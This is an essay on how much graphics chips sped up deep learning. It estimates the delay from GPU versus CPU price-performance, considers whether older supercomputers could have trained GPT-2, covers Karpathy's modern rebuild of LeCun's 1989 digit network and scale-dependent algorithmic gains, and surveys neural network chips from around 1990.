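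h_{t+1} = A_{t+1}A_t h_{t−1} + (A_{t+1}b_t + b_{t+1}).

The chip can merge neighbouring pairs of steps at the same time, then pairs of pairs, so it covers 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. Three repetitions of the procedure were enough. The method ran up to 665 times faster than going step by step.

Danieli and colleagues then trained models with about 7 billion weights using two classic recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The LSTM scored 9.16 and the GRU 9.19, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2, a newer recurrent design with a simpler update rule. So the old networks could compete once someone had found an algorithm to run them in parallel on existing GPUs.

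Danieli and colleagues modified the old recurrent networks. They removed most of the connections inside the memory update to make the method computationally practical, and they added a layer that mixes neighbouring tokens, which the transformer did not get. That layer could account for some of the difference between the models, because Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that adding such layers to transformers consistently improves them.

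Combining attention with recurrence has worked better than replacing one with the other. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in an existing 7-billion-weight transformer with recurrent ones, keeping the training speed about equal. The hybrid reached the same prediction error with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. It was slightly worse at code and general questions after the main stage of training, but ahead in every area after the next stage. Although a few training settings also changed, the comparison suggests that a third to a half of the pure transformer's training computation was unnecessary, even on hardware that supposedly favoured it. Other developers have trained hybrids on as many as 36 trillion tokens, so specialised chips have not stopped the industry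 from trying them.

Attention also has an advantage that doesn't depend on GPUs. A recurrent network must store everything it has read in a fixed-size memory, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the resulting loss of information on long texts as a tradeoff for efficiency. To measure how soon this problem appears, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with up to 8 billion weights. He found that linear recurrent models, a simpler kind, could match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. But when he asked each model for a person's birth year, given in a few short statements scattered among 500 unrelated tokens, every linear model did worse than the transformers of the same size.

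Experiments like these have found savings of less than a factor of two, mostly in designs that keep some attention. If a vastly better design close to the transformer had been overlooked because of GPUs, these experiments should have begun to uncover it. Designs less like the transformer are harder to judge, because all of the models tested were designed for GPUs and ran on them. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg point to the brain, which seems to compute with sparse, occasional signals that suit neither GPUs nor TPUs.

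A fair trial of a new design would be expensive. Allen-Zhu found that differences between designs almost vanished in training runs at the scale universities can usually afford, and his largest runs cost about $100,000 each. Small artificial tests revealed many of the differences at a hundredth of the cost or less, which gives outsiders a cheaper way to make a case for a new design. If a method needed its own chip, someone would have to spend the $30 million to $80 million that Hooker gives as the cost of developing one before anyone could make the full comparison.

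## How many years ahead graphics chips put neural networks

Suppose a graphics card does s times as much useful computation per dollar as a CPU, and CPUs double their price-performance every D years. A researcher without graphics cards can wait for CPUs to become s times better, which takes log2(s) doublings:

delay = D × log2(s).

If D is 2, an advantage of 8 is three doublings, or six years. Advantages of 2.5, 10 and 70 give about 2.6, 6.6 and 12.3 years. Researchers published figures across that range around 2010. The highest advantage is 28 times the lowest, but the delays differ by less than ten years because getting s wrong by a factor of two changes the delay by only D years.

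The formula holds the researcher's budget fixed. It also takes for granted that somebody already knows what to do with the computing power.

### Seventy times or two and a half

The figure of 70 comes from Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. They trained deep belief networks, a kind of neural network then popular for finding patterns in unlabelled data. They used a computer with a dual-core CPU and an Nvidia GTX 280, the card that Cireşan's group also used, and then repeated the work on the same computer without the card. These are the times for one layer to process a million examples:

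| Weights in the layer | Dual-core CPU | With the graphics card | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

Raina and colleagues attribute the larger speedups to larger matrices, which give the card more work to do in parallel. Their timings only partly support this. Between the second row and the last, the card's time per weight fell by about 13%, while the CPU's roughly quadrupled. If the CPU's time per weight had stayed the same, the card would have been about 19 times faster on the largest layer. The method takes roughly ten FLOP per weight for each example, so the CPU was doing about 3.6 billion FLOP/s, some 7% of its theoretical maximum. Raina and colleagues used a fast, well-regarded matrix library, and they don't explain the slowdown.

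The advantage also depended on the type of network. When each group of neurons took input from only one patch of the image, the work broke up into many small matrices and the card was about 10 times faster. For sparse coding, a related method, it was 5 to 15 times faster.

A year later, Intel researchers tested the same model of card against one of Intel's newer CPUs, the four-core Core i7-960 (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010, *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*). They ran 14 small programs and tuned most of them separately for each chip. The card was only 2.5 times faster on average, and the CPU was faster at sorting and at one physics program. In matrix multiplication, the card was 3.9 times faster, at 364 billion FLOP/s to the CPU's 94 billion. In convolution, here an ordinary image filter, it was 2.8 times faster, at 3,500 million pixels a second to the CPU's 1,250 million. At D = 2,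 those two ratios correspond to leads of about four years and three years.

Lee and colleagues argue that earlier studies often compared carefully written GPU code with careless CPU code. Using all four CPU cores made most of their programs three to four times faster. Dividing the data into blocks that fit in the CPU's cache made sorting and searching another three to five times faster. They found a fivefold GPU advantage for one fluid simulation, where an earlier study had claimed a 114-fold advantage.

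Intel's CPU reached 92% of its theoretical maximum in matrix multiplication. If the dual-core chip at Stanford had matched that percentage, the graphics card's lead on the largest layer would have shrunk from 73-fold to about 6-fold. Few researchers in 2009 could have written CPU code that efficient, so the larger figure may better reflect their practical choice. But they also put a lot of work into writing good code for graphics cards, and without the cards, some of that effort would have gone into CPU code.

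Intel had an obvious interest in the result, and critics found faults in the comparison. Bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010) pointed out that Nvidia had released the card in June 2008 and Intel had released the CPU in October 2009. According to TechSpot, Nvidia's Andy Keane complained that Intel should have tested the newer Fermi generation. GPUs were doubling in speed about every 2.3 years, so correcting for the 16-month difference in age would raise the GPU's average advantage from 2.5 times to about 3.7 times, and its advantage in matrix multiplication from 3.9 times to nearly 6 times.

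Intel's comparison also ignored price. In *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, the blogger mrb replaced the GTX 280 with AMD's newer HD 5870, which had 4.37 times its theoretical speed. This raises the graphics card's speed advantage from Intel's 2.5 times to 10.9 times. The AMD card cost about $390 and the CPU $570, so the advantage per dollar becomes 16 times. This is probably too generous, because it assumes programs would have used all the extra theoretical speed and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer.

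For neural networks in 2010, a reasonable range for s is about 4 to 16. With D = 2, graphics cards put neural networks four to eight years ahead.

### When CPUs improve more slowly

That calculation assumes that both kinds of chip improve at the same rate. Suppose instead that GPUs double their price-performance every Dg years and CPUs every Dc years. Let a dollar buy an amount C of CPU computation in year 0. In year t, a dollar spent on GPUs buys s × C × 2^(t/Dg). CPUs reach that level after a further delay of d years, when C × 2^((t+d)/Dc) is equally large. Taking logarithms and solving for d gives

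delay = Dc × log2(s) + t × (Dc/Dg − 1).

The first term is the original delay, calculated at the CPU's rate. The second is the extra delay that builds up if GPUs keep improving faster than CPUs. With Intel's 2.5 for s in 2010, Dg = 2 and Dc = 3, the first term is about four years and the second adds six months for every year after 2010. CPUs therefore reach the 2012 GPU level about five years late, in 2017, and the 2020 level about nine years late, in 2029.

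The rate at which GPU price-performance improves is fairly well established. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that their price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. For the GPUs that researchers used in machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI attributes part of the difference to researchers choosing better cards over time. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has spoken of a 25-fold improvement in speed every five years, but at Epoch AI's rate, price-performance improves about fourfold in that time.

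In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same rate using different data. They studied 102 data-centre cards that Nvidia made between 2007 and 2025. Speed in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.67 years and launch prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar doubled roughly every 2.5 years.

The rate for CPUs is much less certain, and the answer depends heavily on it. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price* uses Geekbench, a test that runs a mixture of everyday programs. The score per dollar grew by about 16% a year from 2006 to 2020, doubling about every 4.7 years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a faster rate for Intel's processors, whose performance rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. At constant prices, their performance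 per dollar would have doubled every 2.7 years. The same passage also says that Intel's prices fell by 42% a year. That fall alone would have let CPUs that started 2.5 times behind in 2010 overtake graphics cards by about 2014. They did not, so the table below uses only the gain in speed.

The last row uses the average rate for CPUs since 1940, a doubling every 2.3 years. Dg is 2.46 in all three rows, and the delays are in years.

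| Measure of CPU progress | Dc | 2012 level, s = 2.5 | 2020 level, s = 2.5 | 2012 level, s = 10 | 2020 level, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geekbench score per dollar | 4.7 | 8 | 15 | 17 | 25 |
| Intel's speed, at constant prices | 2.7 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Long-run price-performance | 2.3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The Geekbench row probably exaggerates the delay. Matrix multiplication, unlike everyday programs, can make full use of the instructions that let a CPU core process several numbers at once, and chip designers kept widening those instructions. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) compared over 4,000 CPUs and GPUs and found that CPUs were generally about ten times slower in theoretical 32-bit speed, but that wider instructions and additional cores were narrowing the gap. One Intel server chip had more than half the theoretical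 speed of Nvidia's most powerful card.

Earlier estimates of the gap were similar. *Sorting with GPUs* (2017) cites a tenfold advantage in 2007, and *Recent progress and challenges in exploiting graphics processors in computational fluid dynamics* (2013) puts it at somewhat more than tenfold. If CPUs had been doubling every 4.7 years and GPUs every 2.46, the gap would have grown about fivefold between 2007 and 2019. Instead it stayed at around tenfold. These figures compare speed without accounting for price, though. The server chip that came close to Nvidia's best cost far more than a gaming card, so CPUs may have fallen further behind per dollar than Sun's figures suggest.

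The 2020 columns are less certain than the 2012 ones, whichever rate is right. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic and Tensor Cores, which Nvidia added to its data-centre cards from 2016, made the cards roughly ten times faster at 16-bit work. Nvidia made those changes largely for AI customers, who without GPUs would have wanted something similar from CPU makers. Someone might also have built a specialised AI chip, which would cap the delay.

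### The long-run record

If graphics chips have a tenfold advantage (s = 10), the delay without them is the time the substitute needs to become ten times better, which can be read directly from histories of computing costs. Among the histories Epoch AI lists, William Nordhaus's 2001 series implies 5.3 years, and one by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber from 2014 implies 5.2. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 series for decimal arithmetic gives 7.7 years, as does the AI Impacts series that begins in 1940. AI Impacts' Geekbench series gives a much longer delay, about 16 years, but AI Impacts warns that this result may not be comparable with older series. Some of the spread also comes from the units, since Nordhaus and others counted simple instructions instead of FLOP.

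These histories support a value of about 2 for D, or slightly more. GPUs gave programmers a jump in arithmetic per dollar around 2007, when general programming for them became practical, but they did not improve unusually fast afterwards. Their price-performance has doubled every 2.46 years, which is no faster than the long-run rate for CPUs. Progress has sped up more recently. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

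CPU progress may have slowed from its old trend at about the same time. Raina and colleagues noted in 2009 that power consumption had capped clock speeds and that further gains were coming mostly from extra cores. If CPU progress would have slowed anyway, a larger Dc is appropriate. With Dc between 2.3 and 3 and s between 4 and 16, CPUs would have matched the graphics cards of 2012 about 5 to 12 years late, assuming a researcher never spends more money.

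### What a larger budget does

A buyer who spends b times as much needs chips that are only s/b times better, so the delay becomes

delay = D × log2(s/b).

A tenfold larger budget would offset a tenfold hardware disadvantage and remove the delay. One of the AlexNet networks took about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP to train, which would have taken a single i7-960 eight weeks at the speed Intel measured for matrix multiplication. Ten of these CPUs, costing $5,700, could in principle have trained it in six days, about as long as Krizhevsky's two graphics cards, which cost $1,000. In practice, the CPUs would have been slower because they would have had to exchange data.

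Google did train a very large network on CPUs at about that time. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores. It had a billion weights, around a hundred times as many as other large networks of the day, and learned from unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The researchers spread each copy of the network over 169 machines and ran five copies on different parts of the data. The copies sent corrections to the weights to a shared set of servers without waiting for one another, so a slow machine did not hold up the other copies. One neuron came to respond to human faces. It distinguished pictures with faces from pictures without them with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

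A Stanford and Nvidia team soon trained a similar network in a couple of days on three machines, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). Their best face neuron scored 88.2% on a comparable test. The advantage in number of machines is more than 300-fold, which would make the delay over 16 years at D = 2.

We can learn little about the chips themselves from that comparison. If Google's cores were as fast as those in Intel's test, well-tuned code could have gotten about 375 trillion FLOP/s from the cluster, compared with roughly 12 trillion from the twelve cards. Even if its cores were half that fast, Google had far more computing power than the cards provided and used very little of it. Some cores only read or sent data, according to an appendix to *Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*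 (2012). Google's team also trained all the layers together, while Coates and colleagues trained them one at a time, which is easier.

The Stanford cluster avoided much of Google's communication problem through faster networking and careful programming as well as GPUs. Coates and colleagues calculated that a card could work out the corrections for 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, but copying those corrections to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds. They therefore bought Infiniband, a much faster network used in supercomputers, and divided each image among the cards so that less data had to move. Their first version of the main calculation reached only 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then rearranged the connections between neurons so that the work became a series of ordinary matrix multiplications, which ran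 two to three times faster. A CPU cluster could also have gained from faster networking and similar optimization, so the ratio of 300 partly reflects good engineering rather than the advantage of GPUs.

Google's project shows that a rich company did not have to wait for GPUs to train a network of this size. Larger budgets also shorten the delay in later years. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computation AI developers want doubles every 6 to 10 months. This is much faster than chips improve, mainly because developers buy more chips and use them for longer. A field growing at that rate would make up a tenfold disadvantage in 1.7 to 2.8 years. But investors and managers fund such growth only after they have seen good results. Without graphics cards, those results would have come later, and developers would have run out of money at a lower level of computation.

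### Fewer people able to experiment

Coates and colleagues thought that Google's solution, which used 16,000 cores, was probably out of reach for most people in deep learning, and that cheaper hardware would let many more of them study very large networks. The number of researchers matters because somebody has to discover a method before anyone can scale it up, and most attempts fail.

Slow training had already affected what researchers tried. Raina and colleagues listed four recent deep belief networks with between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, but they wanted to train one with 100 million. The largest layer they tested took 35 hours to process a million examples on their dual-core CPU, compared with 29 minutes on the graphics card, and they wanted to use tens of millions of examples. Le and colleagues suspected that researchers had failed to find neurons that respond to things like faces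 partly because they had shrunk their networks and datasets to finish training in a reasonable time.

If a higher price delayed each experiment by D × log2(s) years but the same people still ran them all, the discoveries would come that many years late. The delay would be longer if the price drove some researchers away. If only a fraction f of them carried on, each with the same budget as before, the field would do s/f times less experimenting, and the delay would be D × log2(s/f). Losing half the researchers would therefore add D years, or about two. The added delay would be longer if those who left would have had the unusual ideas, and shorter if those who stayed pooled their money and shared computers.

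Abundant computing power did not lead researchers directly to the best method. Coates and colleagues later trained a network with 11 billion weights on 16 machines, but its best face neuron scored 86.5%, slightly worse than the smaller network's. They concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms. Google's billion-weight network, after further training with labels, correctly classified 15.8% of ImageNet pictures among 22,000 categories, a 70% improvement on the previous record. Yet the field soon turned to convolutional networks trained on labelled photographs from the start, after a student trained one on two gaming cards.

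## Whether older computers could have done it if people had known how

The delay calculations so far take the method as given and estimate when hardware would have become powerful enough to use it. We can also take the actual history of hardware as given and estimate how early people could have trained modern networks if they had already known the method. If they could have done so many years before anyone did, cheap chips may have mattered most for discovering the method.

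### GPT-2 on a 2005 supercomputer

Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, works through the example of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Four estimates of the computation needed to train it run from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and Dynomight settles on 10^21. The most powerful computer in the world from 2004 to 2008 was BlueGene/L, which IBM built for $290 million at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. By November 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The training run would have taken

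10^21 / (2.8 × 10^14) ≈ 3.6 million seconds,

or about 41 days. No real program keeps up that speed. At 30% of it, roughly the rate that AlexNet's cards managed, the run takes 138 days, and the lowest and highest estimates for GPT-2 give 26 and 344 days.

Limited memory would have made training GPT-2 harder but probably not impossible. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, and training it in the usual way means storing about four numbers for each, or 24 gigabytes, plus intermediate results. That is little for a $290 million computer. But BlueGene/L's memory was divided into small portions among tens of thousands of processors, so programmers would have had to split the network among them, as Google split one across 169 machines a few years later.

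One of Dynomight's readers doubted that enough text existed. OpenAI used 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web documents, which it chose with the help of votes on Reddit, a site that only opened in 2005. Search engines had indexed billions of pages by then, so enough text probably existed, but somebody would have needed another way to pick out the readable pages.

The missing methods matter much more. Nobody in 2005 had the transformer or Adam, now the standard procedure for adjusting weights. The best available substitute for the transformer was the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that at the scale of 2017's models, a plain LSTM needs about 77 times as much computation as a transformer to predict text equally well. Multiplying 41 days by 77 gives more than eight and a half years at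 full speed. The modified LSTMs in *ParaRNN* did much better, but nobody knew those modifications in 2005 either.

With today's methods, the calculation gives the opposite result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That leaves about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which BlueGene/L could have done in under an hour and a half. Even the $570 CPU that Intel tested in 2010 would have finished in about six months at the speed it reached in matrix multiplication. These times are optimistic, since some of the saving may depend on better-chosen text and the CPU would not have sustained its top speed. But they do suggest that in 2005 lack of knowledge was a much bigger obstacle than lack of computing power.

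### Paying for the failures

Dynomight imagines a civilisation that has forgotten everything about language models except that 10^21 FLOP and a huge amount of text will produce a useful one. Dynomight thinks its engineers would start before they had 2018's computers, because they would know that the effort could pay off. When the United States decided in 1961 to land on the moon, engineers understood the physics and everyone could picture success. In 2000, by contrast, nobody knew how to make language models much better, what a good one would cost, or how good it would be.

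The pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes a Catch-22 in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive demonstrations on existing supercomputers years earlier, and these would have justified the expense. But they could only find the techniques by running many failed prototypes on those supercomputers. Progress therefore had to wait until trials were cheap enough for researchers to fail repeatedly with almost no funding.

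BlueGene/L was the world's fastest computer for four years. At 138 days a run, it could have trained about ten models of GPT-2's size in that time, and the first nine might well have been useless. Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that no supercomputer owner would have given up a machine for years of such experiments. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1998 that computers powerful enough for impressive AI would exist long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for physics simulations, and that AI would have to wait for machines costing about $1,000. Gwern estimates that Krizhevsky's computer, including its graphics cards, cost about $1,500.

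Researchers can run smaller trials, and most did, but Gwern replies that small trials favour the wrong methods. When computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers do better by building in knowledge of the problem, as Sutton also observed. Neural networks then look worse than their rivals, attract fewer people, and acquire a record of failure that discourages funders. Meanwhile, computers keep improving. Eventually a neural network running on one graphics card can beat the best existing method, and the standoff ends because nobody can dismiss the results.

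A hardware overhang is computing power that builds up unused and would allow much better AI as soon as the right methods, money or permission are available. The overhang explains why progress after 2012 was so fast. Researchers who wanted a bigger network could buy more of the computers already on sale instead of waiting for new ones.

Gwern probably exaggerates when he writes that people could have built GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, "decades ago" with the world's computers and science budgets. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In 2005, that would have occupied 36 copies of the BlueGene/L supercomputer for a year at full speed, at a cost of more than $10 billion, or about 120 copies at 30% use. A determined government could perhaps have afforded this 15 years early, but it is much harder to imagine in 1995.

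### Could networks have won in the 1970s?

Gwern goes further and writes that there is "no alternate history" in which neural networks win in the 1970s and deep learning arrives decades ahead of schedule. Introducing convolution in the 1970s or backpropagation in the 1950s would not have helped much, because there would have been hardly anything to run them on. Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google, built a neural network with friends as a graduate student around 1981, after a visit from Geoffrey Hinton. It failed to learn their first real problem after a night and another day of computing, so they went back to symbolic methods. Gwern estimates that a 2020 data-centre GPU could do all that arithmetic in under a millisecond.

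A useful network that people could have trained cheaply on machines of the time would count against Gwern's claim. A commenter on *the perceptron controversy*, an essay about the collapse of early neural network research, suggests TD-Gammon, a 1990s program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The commenter estimates that training it took 2 × 10^13 FLOP and that a million FLOP/s cost $1 in 1970, and concludes that $10,000 of hardware could have trained it in about a day. Those figures actually imply about half an hour, but the price must be far too low. For Norvig's experiment, set in 1981, eleven years later, Gwern assumes a $5,000 computer doing 50,000 FLOP/s. That computer would have needed over 12 years to train TD-Gammon. Training it in a day would have taken about 4,600 such computers, costing $23 million.

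Special-purpose circuits are a better candidate. In 1962 a group at the Stanford Research Institute built MINOS II, which stored a network's weights in a grid of magnetic cores. The same commenter estimates that a larger version could have updated 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second, enough to train TD-Gammon in about two days. A computer engineer replied that such machines would have been very expensive, because a network uses all its weights for every answer, while an ordinary program reuses one small piece of circuitry. The engineer also saw little to gain from networks that small, beyond saving the post office some money by reading digits a bit better.

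Small networks might therefore have had a few successes in the 1970s if somebody had worked out how to build backpropagation into the circuits. That would have kept more people in the field, but it would not have brought AlexNet forward by decades.

The other case to look for is one where researchers had money but not cheap computing. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent heavily on faster chips, supercomputers, expert systems and robots through its Strategic Computing programme. Gwern describes the results as mixed and suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. This fits the argument but supports it only weakly, because DARPA was not funding a long search through neural networks.

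A delay of a few years is easier to blame on people. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, Yann LeCun recalls that other researchers mocked neural networks and that he stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002. Very few people then knew how to train a convolutional network, and six more years of work by one of the best of them might have produced something. Gwern could reply that slow computers caused the mockery, which is fair, but that doesn't mean everybody had to give up at the same time or for as long.

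### The 1989 digit network with modern methods

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested how much LeCun's early work would have gained from later knowledge. He rebuilt the 1989 network that LeCun's group had trained to read handwritten digits from postcodes. It had 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. The original took three days to train on a Sun workstation and misread 5% of the test digits. Karpathy's version trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop's CPU and misread 4.1%. The original images are lost, so he used shrunken pictures from MNIST and could not copy the experiment exactly.

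He then brought in modern methods, each added to the ones before:

| Method | Passes through the training images | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 recipe | 23 | 82 |
| Modern error measure for sorting into classes | 23 | 87 |
| Adam, with gradually smaller steps | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Switching off some neurons at random, and a simpler activation curve | 80 | 32 |

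Modern methods removed about 60% of the errors without enlarging the network. More data helped less. With 50,000 training images and the original methods, the network made 54 errors, and adding the modern methods cut that to 24. After that Karpathy ran out of easy improvements, and he thought that reducing errors much further in 1989 would have taken a bigger computer.

So a visitor from the future could have given LeCun a noticeably better digit reader, but nothing like AlexNet. The running times also illustrate Gwern's argument on a small scale. The five runs in the table take about a quarter of an hour in total on Karpathy's laptop, and would have taken about four weeks on the 1989 workstation. Karpathy already knew which ideas were likely to work, whereas a researcher in 1989 would have had to try the bad ones too, at three days or more for each.

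### Chips or papers sent back to 2008

Participants in an online debate about whether hardware or ideas drove deep learning imagined giving researchers in 2008 either a shipment of modern GPUs or the papers explaining transformers and how to train them. One participant thought the papers would have helped far more. With them, researchers could have joined existing graphics cards into a supercomputer, or ordered custom chips, and had a small GPT-style model working in less than a year. Given only the chips, they would still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, because thinking of experiments, writing the code and studying the results took longer than running the experiments.

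The participant on the other side replied that none of AlexNet's main ingredients were new. Convolution, backpropagation and the network's activation function all existed already, and the difference was that Krizhevsky used more computation. The participant asked which important method had ever worked without a lot of computing.

The claim about the papers is reasonably well supported. At the speed Intel measured, a thousand GTX 280 cards, released in 2008, could have done GPT-2's 10^21 FLOP in about 32 days if moving data between the cards had taken no time. It would have taken a lot of time, as it did on the later Stanford cluster, but a large company could have managed the training in some form.

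But the papers contain the results of thousands of experiments that other people ran on later hardware. Researchers who received them would skip the failed trials as well as the thinking, so the example separates ideas from computing less cleanly than it seems to. Gwern's account is compatible with both sides, because the methods in the papers would have worked in 2008, but researchers at the time could not have written the papers.

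The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers spent more of their time thinking or waiting for runs to finish. If it was mostly thinking, researchers with slower chips would have found the same methods at nearly the same pace, and GPUs brought deep learning forward by less than one would estimate from the hardware figures. Waiting slowed research considerably in 1989, when one run took three days, and it still did in 2009 for the largest networks. After 2012, most researchers ran small experiments on fast GPUs, so waiting mattered less.

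### Methods that only pay at scale

Small experiments are a good guide only if a method that helps a small network also helps a large one. Gundlach and colleagues measure this with a function f(C). If the old method reaches some level of error with C FLOP, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). Suppose that the part of the error that training can remove falls as aC^(−α) with the old method and bC^(−β) with the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

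f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If α and β are equal, C cancels out and the new method saves the same proportion on every computer. If β is larger, the proportion saved grows as computers improve.

When Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time, they found that most saved less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9. They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the largest with 29 million weights. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one, which means β is larger than α.

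Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives a 352-fold gain for the move from LSTMs to early transformers. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text multiplies that by 3.7, and improvements that help equally at all sizes multiply it by only 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be as little as 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold gain assumed for ten years of Moore's law.

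Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found instead, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), that changes in the exponents contributed almost nothing to progress. But they fitted their formulas to published results, in which the newer methods had usually also run on bigger computers, so the two influences are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network side by side, which is better evidence, but they extrapolate a very long way from small models and accept that more careful tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

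Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article for Epoch AI, agrees with Gundlach. His team combined three improvements that work at any size and reduced the computing power needed for a network of 165 million weights 3.5-fold. He estimates that the transformer reduces it 10 to 50-fold or more at large scale. He concludes that researchers need a lot of computing power to discover the most valuable methods. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end GPUs.

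Davidson's objection looks stronger for the transformer than Josephson allows. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already several-fold in networks with fewer than 30 million weights, small enough to train on one gaming card, so an observant researcher could have spotted it in a world with much less computation. But a transformer can be too small to show an advantage. Karpathy also tried a tiny one on the 1989 digits, and it did worse than the old convolutional network.

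Suppose that a world without graphics cards had a tenth of our computation each year. Gundlach's figures imply that f grows roughly as C^0.35, so the transformer's advantage there would be about 2.2 times smaller than it was here in the same year. That world would look further behind than the difference in hardware alone would suggest. But the smaller advantage would not further delay any particular model, because the transformer would work just as well there once its computers caught up with ours. Scale adds to the delay only if people overlook or drop a method because their computers are too small for its benefits to be visible.

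Researchers limited to older computers would also have looked for different methods. In our world, computing power grew quickly, and researchers favoured ideas that made use of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that US export controls cut off from the best chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used about 31 million on more powerful chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Scarcity seems to have pushed DeepSeek towards methods that needed less computation. But Josephson notes that the most important of these also work best at large scale, and DeepSeek could start from transformers that richer companies had already spent years testing.

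## Whether chips built for neural networks would have come anyway

If graphics cards had not been available, somebody might still have built a chip for neural networks, so researchers would not necessarily have been limited to CPUs. On the SIGARCH blog, Reetuparna Das lists 17 neural network chips and machines that companies and universities in the United States, Europe and Japan had already developed in the late 1980s and 1990s. None became a standard tool of AI research.

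### Three chips from around 1990

A group at Bell Laboratories, then AT&T's research arm, worked on neural network chips for about ten years. Its 1991 chip, ANNA, ran convolutional networks and stored each weight as an electric charge on a capacitor. At each of the chip's 4,096 connections, a circuit produced a current proportional to the weight times an incoming number. Currents add up when they meet on a shared wire, so the chip needed no adding circuits and only had to convert the total back into a digital number. This design saved space and power but limited precision to 6 bits for weights and 3 bits for neuron outputs.

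LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, recalls that the ANNA chip ran a digit-reading network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, roughly 500 times faster than the best workstations. That is about 130 million connections a second, or about 3% of the chip's theoretical peak of 4 billion. Sackinger, Boser and Jackel, in *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip*, describe a board that paired ANNA with a digital signal processor (DSP), a programmable chip for handling sound and similar signals. The board could not supply data as fast as ANNA could process it, which is one likely reason for the low speed relative to the peak. It was still 10 to 100 times faster than the DSP alone.

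The AT&T group's digit reader made 5.3% errors on the ANNA chip, compared with 4.9% at full precision, and retraining removed the difference. But a post office or bank wants very few errors and would rather have the machine reject doubtful digits than misread them. To reach a 1% error rate, the retrained version had to reject 11.5% of digits, compared with 9.1% at full precision. AT&T came close to using ANNA for envelopes and bank cheques, then chose software on digital signal processors. By the late 1990s, the group's networks were reading 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States.

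Intel announced its ETANN chip in 1989. It had 64 neurons and stored its 10,240 weights as charges in memory cells that kept them when the power went off. The columnist John Dvorak wrote, "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." The Computer History Museum mentions an attempt to build a missile seeker around the chip and calls neural networks of the time close to a dead end for applications.

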